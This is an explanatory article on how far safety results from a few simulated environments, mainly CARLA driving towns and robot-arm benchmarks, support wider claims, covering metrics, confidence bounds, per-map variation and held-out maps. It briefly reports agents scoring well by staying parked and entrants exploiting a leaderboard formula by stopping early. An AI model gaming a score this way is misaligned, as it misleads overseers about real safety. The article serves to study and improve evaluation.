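# What safety results from a few simulated environments can establish

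## What a closed-loop safety test measures

A simulated safety test puts an agent (such as a robot controller, a driving system or a language model that can run commands) in a software copy of part of the world, lets it act many times, and counts how often something goes wrong. Developers use simulation because real-world testing is slow and dangerous. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, that a company would have to drive an automated car for hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that it kills no more people per kilometre than human drivers do. The company may then need new evidence if it changes the software. A simulator can stage a child running into the road thousands of times without hurting anyone.

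A closed-loop safety test produces a number, such as a collision rate of 0.4%. This number describes how the agent performed in one simulated environment, and it depends on the settings and scoring rule the testers chose as well as on the agent itself.

### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose a human drives past a van parked on the right while the car's cameras record the drive. In an open-loop test, the agent receives the recorded images in order and outputs the path it would take at each one. Testers then measure how far that path lies from the recorded one, usually as an average distance in metres (the "L2 error"). If the agent steers twenty centimetres too close to the van, the next image still comes from the human's car, which kept its distance, so the mistake has no effect on the rest of the drive.

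In closed-loop evaluation, the agent's actions change what it observes next. If a driving agent steers slightly to the right, the simulator might move the car twenty centimetres that way and draw the next image from there. An agent that learned only from good driving has rarely seen this view, so its next decision may be worse. Its errors can accumulate until the car hits a van, or it can correct itself and avoid the collision. An open-loop test can't show either outcome. Similarly, in a closed-loop test, a software agent that deletes a file has to continue without it.

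Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same agents differently. In *Bench2Drive*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained several driving agents on the same data and tested them both ways in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the open-loop test, UniAD-Base's paths differed from the recorded ones by 0.73 metres on average, and DriveAdapter's by 1.01 metres. But in the closed-loop test, DriveAdapter completed 30.7% of its routes without an infraction, and UniAD-Base completed 9.5%.

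Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how general this is in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Across seven agents with published results, the rank correlation between L2 error and closed-loop score was −0.36. Perfect agreement would be −1, because lower error is better, but seven agents are too few to distinguish this result from no correlation. A newer open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions and for leaving the road, had a correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop score across eight agents. Even so, the agent SafeDrive ranked third in open loop and fifth in closed loop. Open-loop results are therefore useful for a quick first check, but a claim about safe behaviour needs closed-loop testing.

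### Episodes, maps and seeds

An *episode* is one run of the agent from a starting state to an end condition, such as arrival, a crash or a time limit. In driving tests, an episode usually follows a *route*, defined by a start point and a destination. A *map* is one fixed simulated environment, such as a town, a building or a scripted world, and any number of episodes can run on it. A *condition* is a setting that can change while the map stays the same, such as weather, traffic, objects or timing. Bench2Drive has 220 routes, five for each of 44 traffic situations. Each route is about 150 metres long and uses one town and one weather setting.

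Chance affects both training and testing. Training a neural network involves random numbers, which the *training seed* fixes. Training the same design on the same data with a different seed produces a different agent, which may drive differently. The *environment seed* fixes the chance events inside an episode, such as where the other cars start or when a pedestrian steps out. Some agents also choose their actions partly at random. For these reasons, *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for simulated robot arms, used three environment seeds for each task and ran the robot ten times on each seed.

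### What counts as safe

The simplest measure is the collision rate, usually the share of episodes with at least one collision. Some testers count collisions per kilometre instead, which is fairer when episodes differ in length. An agent can score well on either measure by staying parked, since it will then rarely hit anything.

Many benchmarks therefore mix harm with progress. CARLA runs a public leaderboard for driving agents, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score as route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty:

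driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

Here R is the percentage of the route that the car covered, nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j, and cⱼ is the weight of that type: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting another vehicle, 0.40 for running a red light, and so on. An agent that drives the whole route and hits one pedestrian scores 100 × 1/(1 + 1) = 50. An agent that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops also scores 50. These two agents are not equally safe, so a driving score alone cannot serve as a safety result. The infraction counts, which are also on the leaderboard, are more useful.

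An earlier version of the score had a worse problem, because it could reward an agent for stopping early. It multiplied the penalties together, so each further infraction cut the score by a fixed fraction. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) analyses the effect. If infractions multiply the score by a factor I for each kilometre driven, and the route is L kilometres long, the expected score after a fraction x of the route is roughly 100 · x · I^(Lx). This rises at first, peaks at x = −1/(L ln I), and then falls. For the paper's own agent, with I = 0.43 and L about 10.3, the peak came at x = 0.115, or about 1.2 kilometres. Stopping the agent early raised its score from 0.96 to 5.10, although it drove no better and covered 11% of the route instead of 69%. Other entrants had found the same trick, and in March 2025 CARLA replaced the formula.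 Under the present one, an agent that commits infractions at a steady rate keeps gaining points as it drives, so stopping early no longer raises its score.

*Safe success* is a stricter measure that counts an episode only if the agent reached the goal and no safety event happened on the way. In one example, Luo and colleagues tell a robot arm to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle stands on top of the can. The bottle falls when the arm grabs the can, but the can reaches the plate, so the ordinary success check passes. Over 97 tasks and four robot policies (programs that turn observations into movements), the robots reached the goal in 33.7% of runs and reached it safely in 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

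Every one of those tasks was designed to contain a trap, so 71% is a poor guide to ordinary work. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead added safety checks to existing benchmark tasks without changing the tasks. Fifteen policies with success rates above 90% on tabletop tasks still broke a safety rule in 18–28% of their episodes. On kitchen tasks, 38–56% of *successful* runs broke one. The rules are strict (pushing a neighbouring object by more than five millimetres is a violation), so many of these violations would do no damage. But a success rate would not reveal the serious ones either. Language models show the same pattern. In the robot-like tasks of *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the models tested, and 41% of its runs were successful but unsafe.

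Success is some evidence of safety. In *SafeManip* (2026), failed runs broke safety rules about 1.7 to 7 times as often per risky moment as successful runs did. But neither success nor a low violation rate is enough on its own. Of the four policies in SafeStage, GR00T left the fewest unsafe final states, but it also completed the fewest tasks (11%), and Luo and colleagues suspect that it seldom reached the point of putting the object down. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures by counting an episode as a failure if the agent missed the goal *or* exceeded its safety limit.

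### Five steps from the test to the world

Suppose an agent does well on a sensible measure. There are five steps over which someone might carry that result, each a wider claim than the one before:

1. The same episode, repeated.
2. New starts on the same map.
3. New conditions on the same map.
4. New maps.
5. The real world.

Each step needs its own evidence, because a test can only show the effects of things that vary within it. If every episode takes place in one town in dry weather, running more of them provides no evidence about rain, and adding rain provides none about a second town.

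Some studies follow part of this ladder explicitly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran a simulated robot arm 30 times in one unchanged scene, 15 times with the target object looking different, and 15 times with the objects moved, then repeated all of these runs with a physical robot. On a cluttered-table task in the unchanged scene, one policy succeeded safely in 24 of 30 simulated runs and 26 of 30 real ones. This is direct evidence about the fifth step, though for one scene. For the third step, *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered driving route with an unaltered one at the same location.

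The fifth step can go wrong in both directions. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a simulator milder than reality creates false confidence, while one with faults of its own creates false alarms and leads engineers to look for defects that the real system does not have. They add that even when a simulator is built from real recordings, someone still has to check that simulated and physical tests produce the same verdicts.

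### Zero collisions in 300 episodes

Suppose a driving agent completes 300 episodes in one simulated town, with new starting points and traffic each time, and never collides. It finishes its routes, so it isn't avoiding collisions by standing still. How low is its collision rate?

Any such test is a sample, so another 300 episodes would have given a somewhat different count. The *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. For a rate p in n independent episodes, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). An agent with 10 collisions in 300 episodes has an observed rate of 3.3% and a standard error of about one percentage point. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate 95% of the time. The simplest method takes the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, which here gives 1.3% to 5.4%.

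*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. If one agent truly collides in 2% of episodes and another in 1%, a test with 300 episodes per agent has less than a one in five chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. A report of "no significant difference" from that test would be little evidence that the agents collide equally often.

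With zero collisions the simple recipe breaks down. Putting p = 0 into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if no doubt remained. Medical researchers met this problem long ago, in small trials where no patient suffers a side effect, and Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the exact answer in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. In driving terms it goes like this. If the true collision rate is p, the agent gets through one episode cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

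(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Episodes, no collisions | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

So the 300 clean episodes seem to show a collision rate below 1%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a clean record would turn up at most about one time in twenty. The rate could still be above zero, and Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from limited data of this kind that a treatment is harmless. An agent that crashes once in every thousand episodes would still pass the 300-episode test 74% of the time. A single collision would have raised the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%.

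A result of zero also depends on how thoroughly the researchers checked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking about this whenever a study reports such a result, along with how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In a simulator, detection depends on thresholds. The SafeStage checks, for example, don't count contacts of 0.1 newtons or less, or contacts that last a single frame.

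The derivation depends on the episodes being independent. GS and colleagues, who apply the same exact method to agents, reset the simulator before every episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. If the testers had run thirty episodes from each of ten starting points, with no randomness in the simulator or the agent, they would have had only ten episodes' worth of evidence, and the bound would be 26%. Even with 300 independent episodes, the 1% bound applies only to further episodes drawn in the same way in the same town. It may not hold on other maps, because all 300 episodes share one road layout.

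## What results from one map can and cannot show

Completing 300 episodes in one town without a collision is evidence that the agent's collision rate there is below about 1%. Developers usually want to make a broader claim, such as that the agent is safe "in urban traffic". Whether the 300 episodes help support that claim depends on which towns it covers.

### Naming the maps

The *population* of a claim is the set of maps it covers and the weight each map gets. Examples are "CARLA's ten official towns, equally weighted", "every layout this road generator can produce at its default settings", and "the districts where the company will operate next year".

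A tester can run an agent in all ten CARLA towns, leaving no town in the population untested. Nobody can run every layout a generator can produce, so some doubt about the untested layouts remains however well the tester measures the others. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make the same distinction for language-model agents. More attempts can make the uncertainty in a claim about a fixed benchmark as small as anyone likes, but even perfect knowledge of the benchmark's tasks leaves uncertainty about the wider population of tasks.

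Some robotics papers are careful to state which environments their results apply to. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses a set of example environments to derive guarantees for robots in new ones, and it treats new environments from a different distribution as a separate problem with its own method. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) computes confidence bounds on a robot's performance and notes that they hold for the environment that supplied the samples. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) tests driving agents in CARLA towns outside their training set, always at clear noon with no other traffic, and limits its conclusions to "the evaluated CARLA protocol".

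Writing the claim with blanks helps show its scope: "On maps drawn from ___, with starts and traffic drawn from ___, this agent collides in fewer than ___% of episodes." If the evidence supports only "Town05" in the first blank, the claim applies only to that map.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose a tester draws M maps at random from the population and runs n independent episodes on each. Score an episode 1 if the agent collides and 0 if it doesn't. The score of episode i on map j is then

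yᵢⱼ = μ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall collision rate across the population. The map effect aⱼ is map j's true rate minus μ. The episode noise eᵢⱼ is everything else, such as an unlucky start or a badly timed pedestrian. The between-map variance, B, is the variance of the map effects, and the within-map variance, W, is the average variance of the noise. On a map with true rate p, the noise has variance p(1 − p).

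The natural estimate of μ is the average of all Mn scores. All n episodes on a map share the same map effect, so averaging them reduces the noise but leaves the map effect at full size. Averaging over M independently drawn maps then reduces both:

variance of the estimate = B/M + W/(Mn)

With one map this becomes B + W/n. Running a million episodes brings W/n close to zero but leaves B unchanged. The average converges to μ + a₁, the collision rate on that map, rather than μ.

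The problem would be harmless if B were small, but one map can't show how large B is either. The usual estimate of the variance between maps starts by summing the squared distances of the map averages from their common mean and dividing by M − 1. With one map, both the sum and the divisor are zero, so the estimate is undefined. A different formula wouldn't solve this. A population in which every map has a collision rate of 0.3% would produce the same data on the tested map as one in which that map has 0.3% and the rest range up to 25%, so no number of episodes on that map could tell the two populations apart.

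Medical statisticians have criticised the same design. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) object to a trial that gave a therapy to one group ("cluster") of older adults with mild depression and compared them with one other cluster. Members of a cluster have more in common than their treatment, so with one cluster on each side the researchers had zero degrees of freedom for separating the therapy's effect from the cluster's. A commentary on a strength-training trial, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition and nutritional intake*, calls the same design a "fatal flaw". The driving equivalent is to run agent A in Town01 and agent B in Town02 and attribute any difference in their results to the agents.

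Even with several maps, pooling all the episodes can easily give the wrong uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each, with success probabilities that varied by task. The average success rate was 0.48 whether they treated the 400 attempts as independent or grouped them by task, but grouping them raised the standard error from 0.025 to 0.073, almost three times as much.

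The same thing happens with real driving results. *CORAL* (2026) trained an agent in CARLA's Town05 and then ran it for 100 episodes in each of eight towns. There was no other traffic, so every collision was with a fixed part of the scene.

| Town | Collisions per 100 episodes | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|
| Town05 (training town) | 1 | 71 of 176 (40%) |
| Town06 | 2 | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Town10 | 3 | 38 of 113 (34%) |
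| Town03 | 5 | 58 of 111 (52%) |
| Town01 | 7 | 55 of 121 (45%) |
| Town02 | 16 | 28 of 185 (15%) |
| Town07 | 22 | 31 of 77 (40%) |
| Town04 | 25 | 59 of 179 (33%) |

The agent's collision rate averaged 11.4% across the seven towns it had not trained in. Pooling the 700 episodes from these towns gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 14%. Treating the town as the unit gives a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval of roughly 3% to 20%. Even the wider interval assumes that these towns resemble a random draw from a larger population of towns, which is a generous assumption because CARLA's designers made them to differ. A tester who had used only Town06 would have reported 2%, one who had used only Town04 would have reported 25%, and either could have run enough episodes to get a narrow interval around that figure.

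### How much 1,000 episodes are worth

The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. When the groups are maps,

r = B/(B + W)

If r is 0, all maps have the same collision rate and it doesn't matter where the episodes take place. If r is 1, every episode on a given map ends the same way, so a second episode there adds nothing. Substituting r into the variance formula gives

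variance of the estimate = (B + W)/(Mn) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

For N fully independent episodes, each on its own randomly drawn map, the variance would be (B + W)/N. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent episodes that would be equally informative about μ:

effective sample size = Mn/(1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.1, then 1,000 episodes on one map are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent episodes. The same number of episodes split evenly across ten maps is equivalent to 1,000/10.9, or about 92.

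As n grows, the effective sample size on one map approaches 1/r but never reaches it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which concerns people rating the answers of language models, rearranges the formula to give the number of correlated observations that match n₀ independent ones, which is n₀(1 − r)/(1 − n₀r). At r = 0.1, it takes 81 episodes on one map to match 9 independent ones and 891 to match 9.9, and no number of episodes is enough to match 10.

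An r of 0.1 is close to the estimate from *CORAL*'s seven unseen towns, where a standard analysis of variance gives about 0.08 for collisions. With only seven towns, that estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.31. Across that range, 1,000 episodes in a single town would be equivalent to between 3 and 35 independent episodes. Estimates from few groups are often this imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks and estimated how reliably a combined safety score would generalise, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

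Borrowing r from another study is risky because the groups may be different things. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.30 and 0.77 for language-model agents on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools. Its groups are questions, and the variation within a group comes from asking the same question again. *Business Arena* (2026) reports 0.626, but its groups are 15 models that all ran in one simulated market, so the figure does not measure differences between markets.

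When r is unknown, the number of groups is a safer guide than the number of observations. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives this advice for medical data, using 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person, as an example. If segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, the 600 carry about as much information as 48 independent segments. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that an expert who attacks a language model with a hundred prompts to find its weaknesses, adapting each prompt to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred. For a claim about new maps, each map tested counts as one trial.

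For a claim about the tested map itself, the 1,000 episodes count as the full 1,000 samples. Effective sample size depends on the claim, even within one dataset. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 rows of clustered data were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Reports should therefore state which claim an effective sample size applies to.

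### The 300 clean episodes again

Suppose collision rates vary across maps according to a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.18 and 8.82. The average rate is 0.18/(0.18 + 8.82), or 2%, and r is 1/(0.18 + 8.82 + 1), or 0.1. Half of the maps have a collision rate below 0.16%, but about one in eight has a rate above 5%.

The tester draws one map at random and runs 300 episodes. On a map with rate p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

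Γ(308.82) × Γ(9) / (Γ(309) × Γ(8.82)) ≈ 0.52

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. So about half of all maps would give 300 clean episodes, although the average collision rate is twice the 1% bound. If every map had a rate of exactly 2%, the chance would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

On maps where the test produced no collisions, the true collision rate is usually far below the 1% bound. But the expected rate on the next randomly drawn map is 2%, the same as before the test.

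The effective sample size gives the right variance for an average but the wrong chance of seeing zero events. At r = 0.1, 300 episodes on one map are equivalent to 9.7 independent ones by this measure, which would make that chance 0.98 to the power 9.7, or 82%. The correct figure, from the beta-binomial calculation above, is 52%. Kaur warns against using the effective sample size this way and recommends the beta-binomial model.

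### Counting maps passed

A tester can also treat each map as a single pass or fail. Fix the rule in advance, for example that the agent passes a map if it completes 300 episodes there without a collision. Let q be the share of maps in the population that the agent would pass. If the tester draws M maps at random, the agent passes all of them with probability q^M. The lowest q that would still give a perfect record 5% of the time is

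q = 0.05^(1/M)

This is the zero-collision bound again, with maps in place of episodes.

| Randomly drawn maps, all passed | Share of maps the agent would pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 5% |
| 2 | at least 22% |
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 | at least 86% |
| 59 | at least 95% |

A clean result in one town is still barely compatible with an agent that would fail in nineteen towns out of twenty. Testing in five towns is much more informative. In the Beta illustration, where q is 52%, the agent would pass five random maps in a row only about 4% of the time.

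Passing is partly luck, so strictly q is the probability that a randomly drawn map, tested once under this rule, ends in a pass.

The bound applies only when maps are drawn at random, but testers mostly choose them by hand. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that most of the CARLA studies it covers use a few of the ten towns, mainly Town01 and Town02, which have fairly simple layouts. Suppose someone picks 59 towns, all with ordinary crossroads, and the agent passes every one. According to the table, it would pass at least 95% of all maps. But if half the towns in the population have roundabouts and the agent crashes at roundabouts, it would pass at most 50%.

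Kaur proves the general case, that a clean record on the test distribution limits the harm rate on that distribution but puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment without an assumption linking the two. The harm could occur in situations that the test almost never includes and deployment almost always does. Fifty-nine variations on one designer's town are also not 59 independent draws, and Milletarì and Kundu caution that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different statistical model.

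If a list of candidate maps exists, the tester can easily fix this problem by publishing the list and using a random number generator to choose from it. Without a list, the tester can still report each map's result separately and limit the claim to those maps.

### What one map can establish

Some useful claims don't depend on other maps at all. One map can show that:

- the agent is able to fail in a certain way;
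- a claim that the agent never fails is false;
- a certain change has an effect on that map;
- one agent does better than another on that map.

One collision is enough to show that a failure is possible, provided the agent was at fault rather than a glitch in the simulator. The tester should check this by replaying the episode with the same environment seed and looking at what happened. Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure produces false alarms with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the failure by 1/ε, which is 100 for a 1% false-alarm rate. When the failure is rare, a test record without failures changes those odds very little.

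A single failure is much weaker evidence about how *often* the agent fails, and it can even favour a lower failure rate. Kaur compares two hypothetical harm rates, 1% and 0.5%, for a test with 520 trials. One harmful result favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would produce about five on average.

One map can refute a universal claim in the same way, provided the map falls within the claim's scope. The *CORAL* agent ran 71 of the 176 red lights it met in its own training town, so the claim "this agent stops at red lights" is false. A claim about an average is harder to refute. The 25% collision rate in Town04 does not refute the claim that the agent collides in fewer than 15% of episodes across the eight towns, because the measured rates average about 10%.

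Causal claims need a comparison in which only one thing changes, as with *Fail2Drive*'s paired routes. *CORAL*'s training lengthens the routes and tightens the rules in stages. To test whether the stages matter, the researchers also trained an agent without them and gave both agents the same 100 pairs of starts and destinations in Town05. The agent trained in stages reached its destination in 99 episodes, and the other in 55. Each version was trained only once, so the result strictly concerns two trained agents, not two training methods. All comparisons of this kind took place in Town05, so they can't show which part of the training helped the agent in other towns, as the paper acknowledges.

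A finding of *no* effect depends on the map at least as much. The same researchers trained a version without LiDAR, the laser sensor that measures distances to obstacles, and it succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, against 99 with the sensor. *CORAL* attributes this result to the routes, which ran along clear roads with no other traffic, so the agent could finish without ever having to locate an obstacle. The result therefore doesn't justify leaving out LiDAR to save money on roads with traffic.

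The same change can also have opposite effects on different agents. A *scaffold* is the software around a language model that gives it tools and turns its outputs into actions. Gringras put language models inside a "map-reduce" scaffold, which splits a question into parts, sends them to several copies of the model and combines the answers. On the same questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, this scaffold lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

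One map can show which of two agents does better there if both face the same starting situations and the tester defines "better". *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compared three driving agents in four CARLA towns that none of them had trained in. The paper's own agent had the lowest average success rate, 5.8% against 6.8% and 14.3%. It also had the lowest average collision speed, 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for each of the others. However many episodes are run, which agent is better depends on whether arriving matters more than avoiding high-speed collisions.

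A ranking of agents on one map may not hold on others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, distinguish two ways a test's setting can affect scores. A map that is equally hard for every agent lowers all the scores without changing the order, while a map that suits some agents better than others can change the order. Running more episodes on that second kind of map only measures the distortion more precisely. Their data come from language models run with different scaffolds, not on different maps. Across 22 benchmarks, rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the models themselves, across scaffolds, had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, and even infinitely many extra tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.10.

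The ranking of two methods can change from one driving map to another. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) compared two methods of controlling surrounding traffic so that it causes a driving system to make mistakes. One method, based on reinforcement learning, did slightly better in Towns 4 and 10, while the other, called KING, did better in Towns 1 and 7. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that Towns 1 and 7 are more rural and have mostly single-lane roads, which leave little room for the lane changes that the reinforcement-learning method partly relies on. A study that tested only Town 4 would have correctly found that the reinforcement-learning method did better there, but wrongly concluded that it does better in general.

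Better statistics on a single map don't remove this limit. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for comparing robot policies. The test strictly controls the chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better, and it can stop early once the evidence is strong enough. This guarantee concerns average performance over the environments that generate the trials, so if all the trials come from one kitchen, it applies only to that kitchen.

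### Would a hard map or a typical map be enough?

A tester might reply that they chose the map because it was the hardest one available, and that an agent that copes with it will cope with the others.

Towns have no fixed order of difficulty. In the *CORAL* results, Town02 has the third-highest collision rate but the lowest share of red lights run, while Town03 has one of the lower collision rates but the highest share of red lights run. Difficulty also changes with the agent and the traffic. Town04 was the worst town for *CORAL*'s agent, which drove on empty roads. In *From Particles to Perils*, where hostile traffic surrounded the car, every driving system committed its fewest safety violations in Town04. A tester could not have predicted these results from the map alone. Learning that a town is the hardest for a new agent requires running the agent in the other towns too, which a single-map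 test does not do.

In exceptional cases, physics determines which conditions are harder. If a car stops in time on the steepest and wettest descent in the population, it should also stop in time on a flat dry road at the same speed with the same warning. This argument is reasonable for braking distance, but it doesn't extend to whether the car detects a pedestrian.

Choosing a *typical* map instead has a different weakness, because no single map may be close to the average. *CORAL*'s seven unseen towns have an average collision rate of 11.4%, but the nearest individual towns are at 7% and 16%. When most collisions happen on a few maps, the typical map is also much safer than the average. In the Beta illustration, the median map has a collision rate of 0.16%, so even a perfect measurement of that map would understate the average rate by a factor of twelve. About 70% of all collisions in that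 population would happen on the one-eighth of maps with rates above 5%.

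## Splitting maps into training and held-out sets

No single map can represent the others, so a tester needs several, including some that are new to the agent. An agent may do well on a familiar map because it drives well or because it has learned that map, and running more episodes there can't show which. A *held-out map* is one that nobody used to train the agent or to choose among versions of it.

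Whether a map is held out depends on the agent. *CORAL* trained on CARLA's Town05, and *Dreaming Across Towns* used it as one of two training towns, but *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* kept it for testing. Anyone who reuses an agent, or part of one such as its vision network, has to find out which maps its developers used.

### The procedure

1. List the maps that the claim covers and note what each contains. In CARLA, for example, researchers often choose Town03 for dense traffic and difficult junctions and Town04 for highways, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Holding out only Town04 could leave the difficult junctions untested.
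2. Divide the maps into three sets before training anything. The agent learns from the training maps. Developers compare versions of it on the selection maps. They leave the held-out maps alone.
3. Freeze the agent, including its settings, and fix the scoring rule and the number of episodes.
4. Run the held-out maps once. This means one planned batch of episodes, with as many environment seeds as the plan requires. If the developers change the agent because of the results, those maps become selection maps, and the next version needs new ones.
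5. Report the result for each map separately, even if the headline is an average.

The selection maps are useful even when maps are scarce, because an agent's performance can change a great deal during training and someone has to choose which saved copy, or *checkpoint*, to use. Klingner and colleagues trained driving agents on data from seven CARLA towns and tested a checkpoint after every fifth pass through the data. In one training run, the driving score in Town05 moved between about 5 and 35 out of 100 and never settled.

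Choosing the checkpoint by its scores in other towns helped, but not reliably. Across four trained agents, the last checkpoint scored between 8.9 and 26.3 in Town05, while the checkpoint that did best on 12 long routes in other towns scored between 22.3 and 30.8. Scores on those 12 routes correlated at 0.79 with scores in Town05 for two of the agents, but at only 0.06 for another.

### One town for training, one for testing

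In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built two towns by hand. They used Town 1, with 2.9 km of road, for training and Town 2, with 1.4 km, for testing. They also split the weather, with four settings for training and two for testing.

They compared three agents. The modular agent had separate programs for seeing, planning and steering. The imitation agent learned from 14 hours of human driving, and the reinforcement-learning agent learned by trial and error from rewards. The hardest task was to reach a destination among other cars and pedestrians, with these success rates:

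| Agent | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Imitation | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

New weather did not substantially reduce the success of the modular and imitation agents, but a new town cut it by more than half. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest this is because the agents had trained in several kinds of weather but only one town. A test that varied only the weather would have made both agents look robust.

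The imitation agent drove 5.38 km between collisions with fixed objects in Town 1 but only 0.40 km in Town 2. Its rate of these collisions rose about thirteenfold while its success rate roughly halved, so the change in success rate was a poor measure of how much less safe the agent became.

This split left a lot untested. Town 2 was the only test town, so nobody could tell whether it was unusual. Agents could ignore traffic lights, and episodes continued after a collision, so an agent could hit something and still succeed. Routes for this kind of task also averaged 770 metres in Town 1 but 360 metres in Town 2.

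Scores in Town 2 then rose quickly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists published success rates for Town 2 with traffic and new weather. The 2017 imitation agent scored 42%, two agents from 2018 scored 62% and 64%, and three from 2019 scored 90%, 94% and 100%.

The agent with 90% came from Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, who also introduced a harder benchmark called NoCrash. It kept the two towns but ended an episode as a failure after any collision above a set force, and it had three levels of traffic. The same design of agent now had these success rates:

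| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

So a town that seemed almost solved still produced many failures once collisions counted and traffic increased. Part of the contrast arises because the 90% reported on the older benchmark is the best result from five training seeds. The NoCrash comparison also changes both the town and the weather, so it can't show how much of the drop from 83% to 56% is due to the town.

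Codevilla and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, all of it from one town. Agents trained on 10 hours of driving mostly did better than those trained on 100, particularly in dense traffic and in new conditions. The researchers attribute this to too little variety in the extra hours.

### Leaderboard 2.0 and Bench2Drive

According to Zimmerlin and colleagues, CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 has 90 training routes in Town12, 20 validation routes in Town13 and secret test routes in Town14. The routes average 8.67 km in Town12 and 12.39 km in Town13. Each route in these two towns contains around 100 *scenarios*, which are staged events such as a construction site blocking the lane.

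Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their agent, TF++, on the Town13 routes after training it with and without data from that town. It completed 68.5% of the average route with the data and 50.2% without it. Yet the driving score then in use was lower with the data (0.96) than without it (1.08), because the formula could lower an agent's score for driving further.

The Leaderboard's split tests agents on new roads but not on new kinds of event, because the scenarios in all three towns come from the same list of 38 types. An agent that has learned a fixed response to each type can reuse those responses in Town13 or Town14.

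Bench2Drive tests agents in towns and scenario types that also appear in its training data. Jia and colleagues supply 10,000 training clips that cover 12 towns and the same 44 scenario types as the 220 test routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues therefore call it a "training" benchmark. Each short route tests one scenario, so the benchmark is useful for finding which skills an agent lacks. But a good result supports claims only about new episodes in familiar towns.

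### PlanT 2.0 with and without Town13

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report a larger effect of withholding Town13. Their agent receives the exact positions of nearby objects from the simulator, so its errors can't come from misreading camera images. They trained it with three seeds and evaluated each version with three seeds, using a normalised score that avoids the fault in the old driving score.

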